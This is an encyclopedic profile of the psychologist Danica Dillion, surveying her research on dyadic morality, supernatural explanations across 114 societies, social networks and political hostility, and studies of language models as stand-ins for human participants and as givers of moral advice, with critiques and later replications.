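# Danica Dillion: Career and Research on Morality and Language Models

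## Education and doctoral research at Chapel Hill

Danica Dillion is a moral psychologist who studies how people actually judge right and wrong. Dillion's best-known papers concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions. With the social psychologist Kurt Gray and several computer scientists, Dillion has studied whether LLMs could stand in for human research participants and how people rate the moral advice LLMs give.

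Dillion earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Whitman College in Washington State and a doctorate in psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to *Danica Dillion*, a profile from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where she later took up a post. She did her doctoral work in Gray's research group and held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. An undated version of the Deepest Beliefs Lab's *People* page lists her as a third-year student under the surname Wilbanks, which also appears in *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events*, a Springer Nature press release about one of the studies below. The lab page gives three interests: how the structure of social networks affects hostility between political camps, how religious beliefs change over time, and how people adapt to new technology.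 Her papers on language models grew out of the interest in technology.

### Gray's account of moral judgment

Gray's group, the Deepest Beliefs Lab, was at Chapel Hill until 2025, when it moved to Ohio State University, according to the lab's *News* page. The lab studies morality, religion, artificial intelligence and "mind perception", meaning how people decide who or what has a mind. Gray thinks mind perception explains morality. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Kurt Gray* profile, he describes two dimensions along which people perceive minds: agency, the capacity to act on purpose, and experience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. A typical wrong involves an intentional agent who causes harm and a "patient" who suffers it. Gray holds that people understand all moral acts through this pair, whatever the acts look like. He and the psychologist Chelsea Schein call the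 theory dyadic morality.

*Outrage Explained* (2024), in the university's research magazine, Endeavors, describes part of the evidence, a survey of more than 2,000 people. Gray and his collaborators asked participants to compare the minds of beings including babies, chimpanzees, dogs, dead people, robots and God by their ability to plan, remember and control themselves, and to feel hunger, fear or rage. The answers fell into two clusters, which Gray calls "thinking doers" and "vulnerable feelers". Participants saw God as a doer, babies as feelers, and adult humans as both. To tie the two kinds of mind to moral judgment, the researchers also asked which beings it would be more painful to harm, and which would deserve more punishment for causing a death.

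A man leaves his dog tied up outside on a freezing night. A passer-by hears it whining and condemns him, because she sees a creature that can suffer and a man who could have chosen otherwise. If she then learns that an ambulance took him away that afternoon, she blames him much less, because nobody decided to leave the dog there, though it is just as cold. If she instead thinks of dogs as little more than machines, she may not object even to a deliberate act, because she sees hardly any victim. Two neighbors could agree that it is wrong to hurt the helpless and still disagree about this case, because they disagree about how much a dog feels.

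Gray explains political disagreement in the same way. On its *Research* page, the Deepest Beliefs Lab argues that everyone has the same harm-based moral mind and that people disagree about who needs protection. Some psychologists argue instead that liberals and conservatives have different moral minds. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, for instance, holds that conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In one of the lab's studies, liberals saw the environment as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and the divine as less vulnerable. Gray uses this difference to explain why liberals see Arctic drilling as more wrong than conservatives do, and burning a Bible as less wrong.

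The difficulty is telling whether perceived harm causes condemnation or follows it. Someone who finds Bible-burning repellent may condemn it first and think of a victim afterwards, and if people can find a victim for any wrong after the fact, the theory becomes hard to refute. Schein and Gray address part of this problem in two 2016 articles listed on the Deepest Beliefs Lab's *Papers* page. One describes a "dyadic loop", in which seeing harm and seeing wrong reinforce each other. The other, written with Ryan Ritter, argues that disgust leads to condemnation through perceived harm. The loop is a plausible account of how people think, but it is a weaker claim than the claim that harm comes first.

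### Religion as explanation in 114 societies

If people look for an agent whenever they see a victim, they should turn to gods and spirits when suffering has no human culprit. Consistent with this, earlier research found that people are more likely to attribute a family's death to God when a dam bursts by itself than when a worker deliberately releases the water. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Dillion and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Supernatural explanations across 114 societies are more common for natural than social phenomena* (2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Jackson was the first of seven authors, Dillion the second and Gray the last. Dillion also explained the findings to the press.

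The researchers studied 114 nonindustrial societies using ethnographies (written descriptions of how a people lives) from the eighteenth to the twentieth century. The societies included hunter-gatherers such as the ǃKung of southern Africa, gardening peoples such as the Alorese of Indonesia, and large societies with cities, such as the Javanese and the Turks. For each society, the researchers rated supernatural explanations of each kind of event as absent, uncommon or common. Most explanations involved gods, ancestor spirits or human practitioners of magic, as Dillion told the journalist Conor Feehly in *Why We Believe That the Supernatural Causes Natural Events* (2023). Some involved impersonal forces such as karma and the evil eye.

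The team compared natural events, which have no clear human cause, with social events, which do. The Kapauku, in what is now Indonesia, believed that the stars were the lit ends of cigarettes smoked by spirits in the sky, and that a mythical beast caused earthquakes by thumping its tail. An example involving a social event is the Thonga belief in a medicine that fermented through a hole in its container when war was near.

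The researchers give the percentages in their Behavioral Scientist essay *God of the Gaps*. Supernatural explanations for disease were present in 96 percent of the societies, compared with 92 percent for food scarcity, 90 percent for natural hazards, 82 percent for murder, 67 percent for warfare and 26 percent for theft. All but one of the societies had a supernatural explanation for at least one natural phenomenon.

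The prediction held, though less clearly than the headline suggests. A simple average of the three natural figures is about 93 percent, against 58 percent for the three social ones, and theft accounts for a good part of the difference. Without theft, the social average rises to about 75 percent. Murder fits the prediction less well, since it has a human culprit by definition, yet its figure is only eight points below that for natural hazards. The researchers answer that people may still have no visible culprit, because a murder can go unsolved and because, in a society with little trust, people may decide that a relative who died of natural causes was a victim of witchcraft.

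That reading fits another finding, that supernatural explanations of social events were more common in larger and more urban societies. Dillion's explanation to Feehly was that individual motives are harder to follow when there are more people to keep track of, so a thief or murderer is more likely to stay anonymous. Other explanations are possible. People in large societies may worry more about crime and war or trust each other less, and these societies may have more religious professionals who offer supernatural help for a fee. The researchers concede that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

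The older "god of the gaps" idea is that religion fills gaps in human understanding, and the essay traces it to Nietzsche and the evangelist Henry Drummond. Jackson, Dillion and their co-authors emphasize one particular gap, the missing agent. The two ideas are hard to tell apart with these records, because a society without germ theory or seismology had neither a culprit nor a mechanism for disease and earthquakes. A sharper test would need events that nobody had caused on purpose but whose mechanism people understood well, or events that someone had caused on purpose but whose mechanism people did not understand well.

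The evidence also depends on what the ethnographers chose to write down. An observer much more interested in rain rituals than in petty theft would leave a record in which people seem not to connect theft with spirits. The essay suggests that the earliest religious beliefs may have been attempts to grapple with nature, which goes far beyond what texts that begin in the eighteenth century can show. It also links belief in God as the ultimate architect of the weather to doubts about man-made climate change in the present-day United States. That link may well be real, but a sample of nonindustrial societies does not test it.

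### Close-knit circles and political hostility

Dillion's research on social networks, meaning the ties among a person's family and friends, used survey data from Americans. The researchers predicted that people whose friends and relatives are close to one another would feel a strong sense of unity with them, project that feeling onto Americans they have never met, and so feel less animosity toward political opponents.

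To measure how tightly knit a circle is, they asked each participant to list the seven people closest to them, and then to rate how close each pair of those seven are to each other, on a six-point scale from complete strangers to extremely close. Seven people make 21 pairs. The "density" of the network is the average over the pairs:

density = (sum of the 21 closeness ratings) / 21

Suppose strangers score 1, extremely close pairs score 6, and a participant names four relatives who are all extremely close to one another and three friends from different periods of life who know nobody else on the list. The relatives make six pairs at 6 points each and the other fifteen pairs get 1 point each, so the density is 51/21, or about 2.4. If everybody on the list were extremely close to one another, the density would be 6.

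The researchers measured warmth toward a member of the other political camp, on a scale from 1 to 10, and openness to engaging with an opponent. They related these outcomes to density using coefficients that behave much like a correlation. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from -1, where one falls exactly as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to 1, where they rise in step. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter.

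The study's *Supplemental Materials* report uneven results. A first pilot, with 195 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported the prediction. Density predicted both openness (a coefficient of 0.22) and warmth (0.24), and in separate checks the association held after controlling for participants' politics and for the size, racial diversity, inequality and political makeup of their local area.

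A second pilot with 373 people did not reproduce this. The overall coefficients were 0.05 for openness and -0.13 for warmth, neither distinguishable from zero. Density was still associated with a sense of unity with family, but not with friends. Between the pilots, the researchers had rewritten the unity questions, separating family from friends and dropping items about "community" as too vague. Those changes might explain some of the difference in the unity results, but they are unlikely to explain why the simple link between density and warmth disappeared.

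Because the first measure had produced a null result, the researchers tried another in that pilot, the density of social networks in the participant's postal area. It predicted warmth (0.16) and openness (0.15), but this is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it beforehand.

They then pooled the two pilots with their first main study, for a total of 1,106 people. Density had a correlation of 0.15 with openness and 0.07 with warmth. Both correlations are statistically significant but small, with density accounting for roughly 2 percent of the variation in openness and 0.5 percent of the variation in warmth. The path central to the theory, from density through unity with close others and then with distant Americans, had a coefficient of about 0.02 for each outcome. In the same full model, the overall effect of density on warmth fell just short of significance.

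These analyses also compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show that having a denser network of friends makes anyone friendlier. Some people may tend to report closeness with everyone, including friends, compatriots and even opponents. Consistent with this, people with denser networks also reported more unity with people all over the world, with a coefficient of 0.15, the same as for openness. The projection theory would predict this too, and the surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Following the same people as their networks became denser or sparser would provide better evidence.

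Of the personal characteristics the researchers checked, including age, income, party and ideology, only religiosity predicted density. More religious participants had somewhat denser networks. The institutional profiles describe Dillion's research in this area as being on "variation in moral beliefs across social network structures", which is broader than what these surveys measured. The surveys asked how people feel about political opponents, so they do not show whether people in dense and sparse networks also differ over which acts are wrong.

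### Methods for studying changing beliefs

A Penn State profile of Dillion, from a research consortium on morality, lists three methods: ethnographic analysis, text analysis and agent-based modeling. The religion study used the first two to turn descriptions of vanished or much-changed ways of life into data that researchers could compare across societies. In agent-based modeling, a researcher writes simple rules for simulated individuals, lets them interact over many rounds and observes the patterns that emerge. Gray's lab has used such models to study how a population splits into "us and them", and Gray co-wrote a guide to the technique for social psychologists in 2017.

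All three are useful for studying how beliefs change, because the change is often too slow or too long past for a laboratory experiment. Old texts preserve some of the beliefs of people researchers can no longer interview. A simulation can run a network of believers through generations in an afternoon, but its agents have only the psychology the researcher gave them.

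## Language models as research participants, 2023 to 2024

A language model can also simulate a person, but its answers are based on text that real people wrote rather than on a researcher's rules. In July 2023, Dillion and Gray published *Can AI language models replace human participants?* in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* with Niket Tandon and Yuling Gu of the Allen Institute for AI. The short article reports one test of a model and discusses when an "AI participant", a language model that answers a study's questions in place of a person, might be useful.

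The team had doubted that a model could capture human judgments at all. Gray recalled in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that he had at first thought experiments would be off limits.

### The test on 464 moral scenarios

The researchers took their scenarios from five published papers in which people had rated how moral various acts were. The acts included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. Ratings ran from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral).

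The model was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that the company has since retired. The researchers set aside 16 scenarios with their human ratings as examples to show the model how people use the scale. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an essay that describes the study's companion website, each prompt contained an instruction, four of these examples drawn at random and a new scenario to rate. The model rated the other 464 scenarios this way.

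The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, which means the two shared about 90 percent of their variation. Earlier models had reached 0.79 on the cruder task of classifying acts as immoral or not. In the one dataset where the team compared subgroups, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for every gender and age group. This may be because the groups largely agreed with each other, in which case ratings that correlated highly with one group would correlate highly with the others.

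A model that had seen the published scenarios in training might be repeating its training data, a problem known as leakage. To check for this, the researchers gave the model the opening of a scenario and had it write the rest. Its continuations differed from the published wording, so they concluded that it had not memorized the scenarios. The check rules out word-for-word recall, but the model could still have learned from discussions of the same scenarios or from thousands of similar stories.

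People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models struggle where intuitions compete, such as team loyalty and good sportsmanship. They thought moral judgment might otherwise be easy for a model, because so much depends on whether a scenario contains an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, the three elements of Gray's own theory. The test did not vary these elements separately, so it cannot show that the model used them.

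### Four routes from minds to data

To explain what a model's answers could reveal about people, the team drew a diagram with four routes for collecting data:

- Route 1: researchers give people a questionnaire or a scenario.
- Route 2: researchers study what people express of their own accord, for instance on social media.
- Route 3: researchers give a model a questionnaire or a scenario.
- Route 4: researchers collect large amounts of text that models have produced in many settings.

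Training connects the human half of the diagram to the machine half, because models learn from human expression. A psychologist who wants to learn about people from a model's answer has to reason back from the answer to the training text, and from the text to the people who wrote it. Either step can fail, because people do not write down everything they think, some groups write far more than others, and companies adjust their models after the initial training. The 464-scenario test checked Route 3 against Route 1 for one topic.

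The practical advice was cautious. A model can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, and researchers might use one to test early hypotheses, pilot new questions or look for further support after a human study. It would be poorly suited to studying littering, gestures or crowds, which requires observing behavior. It would work best for general estimates about Western English speakers and could not model people whose cultures are missing from its training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Even within the United States, most models failed to capture the views of people over 65 and the very religious.

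Dillion and colleagues wrote that perhaps the most important limit was that any one model "can act as only a single participant". It learns from many people but tends to reduce their views to the most common one. They also recommended that researchers change their beliefs only slightly in response to data from models. A researcher who thought a hypothesis was 50 percent likely to be true might move to 55 percent if a model's answers supported it, but would still need data from people to become much more confident.

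### What a correlation of averages leaves out

A high correlation does not mean that two sets of numbers are the same, and a correlation of averages contains no information about disagreement. In this invented example, four people rate four acts, and a model gives the same rating every time it sees an act:

| Act | People's ratings | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a stranger | -4, -4, -2, -2 | -3 | 0.5 |
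| Lying to protect a friend | -4, -4, 2, 2 | -1 | 1.5 |
| Reporting a relative to the police | -2, -2, 4, 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Giving blood | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The model's rating is always 2 plus half the human average, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But the model rates mocking a stranger as slightly moral, and its answers don't show that people disagree about the lie and the relative.

Milder versions of both problems appear in real data. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) gave 30 of the 2023 scenarios to people and to four models. Ratings from one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, correlated at 0.99 with the human averages. People rated the execution of surrendering troops -2.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.37, while GPT-4o-mini rated it -4 on all ten tries.

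These 30 scenarios were also easy to sort into good and bad, since people's average ratings were all either below -1.9 or at least 2.4. Based on the published averages, a rater who gave every good act 3 and every bad act -3 would also have had a correlation of about 0.99. The full set of 464 scenarios included milder acts and was probably a harder test, but telling good from bad would still have accounted for a large part of the correlation.

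### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models were responding more to familiar wording than to meaning. They changed a word or two in each scenario, which altered its meaning but kept the text nearly the same. In one, a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". After exclusions, the study had 374 American participants, each of whom rated either the original or the reworded set.

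People's average for the beard scenario rose from -2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from -3.9 to -3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, people's average fell from 2.6 to -1.35, while the model's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

Across all 30 scenarios, the human averages shifted by a mean of 2.20 points and the models' by between 0.42 and 1.25. The correlation between models and people fell from 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording to between 0.46 and 0.64. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

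This is good evidence that the original correlation did not carry over to new scenarios, but the test was unusually hard. Several rewordings are bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and few real studies would include them. The result on the prisoner scenario is harder to excuse, because the wording is plain and a psychologist might well use it. Schröder and colleagues also did not retest the original system. They describe GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model from the 2023 study, but that study used text-davinci-003. All four models they tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may be much better at detecting a changed word.

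Models can also react to changes that should not matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral choices shifted when they relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The 2023 study asked for ratings instead of choices, so this bias does not apply to it directly, but the finding shows that relying on a single way of asking is risky.

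### Replacement or supplement

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, with D'Alessandro and two other co-authors, replied within weeks of publication. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023) argues that none of the proposed uses would replace participants. Generating hypotheses never required participants. Piloting questions does, but partly to find out where people misread them, and a model that is very good at processing text will not make the same mistakes. Using a model to corroborate human data still requires someone to collect that data.

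The reply by Harding and colleagues differs little from the original article on the main conclusion, because Dillion and colleagues had also written that models would probably never fully replace people. The reply works better against the article's title and its more hopeful passages. It also poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to go further than Dillion and colleagues did. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, people might really judge it that way, or the model might have responded to some odd feature of the wording, and only a study with people can settle which. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can justify a small change in belief, but point out that many things can do that without counting as experimental data. Weak evidence may still be enough to help researchers decide which of fifty ideas to test first.

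Their last argument is that moral views change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes toward LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model reflects the opinions of a past period. Companies can train new models on newer text, but only after people have changed their minds and written about it, so a psychologist who wants to observe the change as it happens needs human participants.

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin made a broader case in a 2024 preprint, later published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. Dillion was among those who commented on early drafts. The six errors are:

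- equating the prediction of text with human intelligence
- assuming that a model represents the average person
- treating matching answers as an explanation of how people think
- attributing a mind to the model
- treating labels such as "Black woman" as if they implied a fixed set of views
- substituting a model's data for human evidence

Some of these criticisms fit the 2023 article better than others. Lin (2024) argues in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that researchers cannot assume a model mirrors the average person, because developers build models to be accurate and helpful, and often to outperform people. Dillion and colleagues had measured the match for one set of scenarios, so the objection applies to topics they had not tested. Lin also objects to their phrase "machine minds". The phrase can confuse readers, but the results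 do not depend on it. He also cites the article for the term "synthetic AI participants", which Dillion and colleagues were quoting from a company that sells them.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model is like a "single participant". Lin replies, correctly, that one model can play a teenager, a pensioner or an expert, depending on the prompt, but its answers do not necessarily vary in the way people's do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), by Jessica Hullman, David Broska and two co-authors, cites six comparative studies that found less variation in models' answers than in people's. On this point the evidence favors Dillion's more pessimistic view.

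### The validation problem

Hullman described the statistical problem in a December 2025 blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some human results and then trust it on related questions where they have no human data. The paper that followed draws on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to explain two conditions that must hold for this to be safe. The model must not have been trained on the kind of scenario under study. Its errors must also not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, and even small errors can change it.

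Suppose religious people rate an act at -2 on average and nonreligious people at -1, a gap of 1 point. A model rates it at -1.75 for the first group and -1.25 for the second. It is off by only a quarter of a point each time, and with groups of equal size the errors cancel out overall. But its estimate of the gap is 0.5, half the true value. In general, if Z marks the group and e is the model's error, the bias in the estimated gap is

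bias = Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

where Cov measures how far the error varies along with group membership and Var is the variance of Z. The bias is zero only if the errors are unrelated to the group.

Hullman and colleagues also describe a large comparison in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 earlier studies. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A researcher who looked only at the first figure would have far too much confidence in a positive result from a model.

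The human results are also an imperfect standard, because many published findings do not replicate. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) therefore screens the hypotheses from 12 reconstructed studies against later human evidence before testing models on them.

The alternative that Hullman's group favors is statistical calibration. A researcher collects answers from some people, measures how far the model is off for them, and corrects the model's answers to a much larger set of questions. For a simple average:

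estimate = (model's average on the large set) + (average of human minus model answers on the shared set)

If the model's ratings average -2 on the large set and are 0.4 too harsh on the shared set, the estimate is -1.6. The method still needs human participants, and the savings have been modest. Hullman reports that in the few existing demonstrations, adding model data helped at most about as much as adding 15 percent more participants.

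This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2023 article, because its authors called their result "just one anecdote" and made no strong claims about other topics. It applies more to the suggestion that models could take long surveys that would bore people. That is useful only if the models' answers can stand in for human ones, which a correlation on 464 short scenarios does not establish.

### Predicting values across cultures

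Dillion's next project with Tandon, Gu and Gray tested models on the differences between people that the 2023 study had averaged out. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) is a test for language models built from a large international survey. Wenlong Zhao and Debanjan Mondal of the University of Massachusetts Amherst led the work, and Dillion was the fourth of six authors.

The data came from the World Values Survey, which asked 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories about topics such as family, religion and politics between 2017 and 2022. After cleaning the data, the team had 93,278 participants, 239 questions about values and 42 about background. Each of the about 21.5 million examples contains a person's background, one question about values and that person's answer. The model predicts the answer from the background and the question.

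For a first trial, the researchers chose 36 questions and three background traits: continent, urban or rural home, and level of education. They sampled five people per question from each of 46 combinations of these traits, for a total of 8,280 examples. They gave the model each person's country, type of settlement and education.

To score a model, the researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the whole distribution of predictions with the human one. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of the people answer 0 and half answer 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 gets the average right, but its distance is 0.5 because every prediction would have to move by half the scale. Unlike a correlation of averages, this measure penalizes a model for failing to predict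 disagreement among people.

The models date from 2023, and all are now obsolete. The last row shows what a rater would score by spreading its guesses evenly over the possible answers. Its percentages come from counting the published distances for each question:

| Model | Questions within 0.2 | Questions within 0.1 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% | 0.30 |
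| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% | 0.14 |
| Even guessing | 64% | about 33% | 0.17 |

GPT-3.5's 75 percent looks much less impressive beside the last row. The model did far better than evenly spread guesses where people mostly agreed. On the importance of family, its distance was 0.02, against 0.48 for the guesses. It did worse than the guesses on whether incomes should be more equal, where people's answers were spread out, at 0.23 against 0.09. The 2023 article had warned about this collapse into a common opinion, though the setup contributed to it. The researchers had the model always give its most likely answer, so it made the same prediction for any two people with the same country, settlement type and education.

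Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) reused the test in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. They had gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, answer as more than 90,000 invented characters, and fewer than 60 percent of the comparisons came within 0.2. The study compared much narrower demographic groups, and its characters covered every possible combination of ten cultural traits, however rare, so the result does not mean models had become worse.

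In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two co-authors asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking the models in local languages did not remove the underestimate.

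Hullman's second condition rules out errors like these, which depend on the country. A researcher who used these models to compare moral concern in Canada and Morocco would get a biased answer no matter how many people they simulated. Some of the gap could come from the human data, since the main survey was online and people in some countries may be more likely to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. But Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar weakness using other surveys. Their multilingual model's moral judgments varied by language, but this variation did not preserve the moral diversity between countries, and the judgments again matched public opinion best in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

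## The study of GPT-4o's moral advice, 2024 to 2025

The earlier tests scored a model by how closely its answers matched people's. That works for acts most people agree about, such as stealing a parking space. It works less well for dilemmas that divide reasonable people, because there is no agreed answer to match. People who ask for advice also usually want reasons, not only a verdict. In a study first posted online in 2024, Dillion, Gray, Tandon and Debanjan Mondal, who had co-led the work on the World Values Survey, asked people to rate a model's reasons.

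In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral abilities. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Researchers asked the model to justify its judgments in only 33 of the papers.

Seven of the papers used some form of Moral Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. The moral version limits the conversation to right and wrong. A machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so the researchers who proposed it also described a comparative version. In that version, judges decide which answers are more moral instead of guessing who wrote them, and the machine passes if they find its answers at least as moral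 as the human ones. Dillion's team used the comparative version.

### GPT-4o against "The Ethicist"

In the first of two studies, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments slightly more often.

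The second study held the AI to a higher standard by comparing its advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 participants rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, on 50 dilemmas. GPT-4o scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but there was no significant difference on nuance.

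Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an essay by a psychologist, lists nuance among the model's advantages. Both accounts could be right if GPT-4o's average was higher but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's lead over Appiah seems to have been narrow, since Schröder and colleagues write that participants judged it "slightly superior" in morality, trustworthiness and correctness.

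Participants did not know that some of the advice came from an AI, but in both studies they could often identify the AI's text. GPT-4o would therefore have failed the original test, although it passed the comparative one. All the participants were American, so people elsewhere might rate the advice differently. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also note that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may already have seen Appiah's replies to them.

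### From expertise to perceived expertise

The 2024 preprint was titled *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, and its subtitle stated that GPT-4o gave better moral guidance than an expert ethicist. The team went further in the text, writing that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Scientific Reports* under the title *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*.

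The new title is weaker in two ways. It says the model "rivals" the ethicist instead of outperforming him, and it calls the expertise "perceived". The second change matters more, because the team measured people's perceptions of the advice. A patient can find a doctor's explanation trustworthy and thoughtful even though the diagnosis is wrong. A later scan may reveal that mistake, but there is no comparable test for whether someone should tell a friend about a partner's affair.

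The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection to the preprint. He told Scientific American that a crowd worker reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about at length, and that it was wrong to treat the average of such reactions as more reliable than Appiah's judgment. In the essay, the psychologist adds that people do not always recognize good advice, and that experts do not always give it. In one series of experiments with a word-search game, players advised by the top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. These points cast doubt on the ratings, but also on Appiah's advice as a standard.

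### Students, clergy and other judges

Other researchers have run similar comparisons with different judges and human opponents. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the test on the same people. They asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates why each of ten acts, including robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. They kept the model's first answer and the best student answer for each act, and 286 American adults compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written one answer in each.

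Scores could range from 10 points in the students' favor to 10 in the model's. The median was 3 points in the model's favor for intelligence, 2 for rationality and agreement, and 1 for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not clearly differ. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of participants correctly identified the computer's answer more than half the time.

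Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) got less favorable results in *A moral Turing test* with two older models, including text-davinci-003, which Dillion had used in 2023. Participants correctly identified the source 64 percent of the time with one model and 71 percent with the other. They preferred human answers on nonmoral questions, but preferred text-davinci-003's answers on dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley.

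Participants also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. They may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have guessed that answers they disliked came from a machine. If they were prejudiced, any suspicion among Dillion's raters that GPT-4o's answers came from an AI would have lowered its scores, so that suspicion would not explain its lead.

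Meincke and colleagues ran the closest check on the Appiah result, using 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release. Their raters were 100 people from an online panel, 69 business students, and 17 experts (academics and clergy). GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale of usefulness, but the difference was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48).

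Other participants saw both replies to a dilemma and had to choose the more useful one. Overall, they chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The online panel chose it 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the business students 51.3 percent. Only the online panel's preference was statistically significant. This partly answers Marcus, because trained judges did not clearly favor Appiah either. But only 11 experts made these choices, too few to rule out a substantial preference in either direction.

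### Wording and tone

Raters may have been responding to how the advice sounded. Dillion's team analyzed the texts to check for this, and The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. The wording could explain part of the difference in ratings but not all of it.

Aharoni's comparison has the same problem. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. About 70 percent of participants mentioned length as a difference, and the same share mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's high ratings to style. Tone can also lower a model's ratings. The University of Melbourne's *Move over, agony aunt* reports that users rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's social advice poorly because it neglected their feelings, although the advice often showed a better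 understanding of their situation than they had.

Meincke's team tried to remove the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. The AI's lead in the ratings was then indistinguishable from zero, though people still modestly preferred its advice when choosing directly. Style may also explain Dillion's result, but the two teams used different models, dilemmas and questions, so the comparison can't confirm it. A better test would be to rewrite Appiah's recommendations in GPT-4o's style and GPT-4o's in Appiah's, and have people rate all four versions. Even that would not fully separate style from content, since a kind tone may be part of what makes advice good.

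### The same question asked two ways

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether rewording a question reverses a model's moral advice. A reader cannot detect such a reversal from a single answer. The researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o. The models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing, known as omission bias, than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned toward answering "no", even when the question was reworded so that "yes" gave the advice that "no" had given before.

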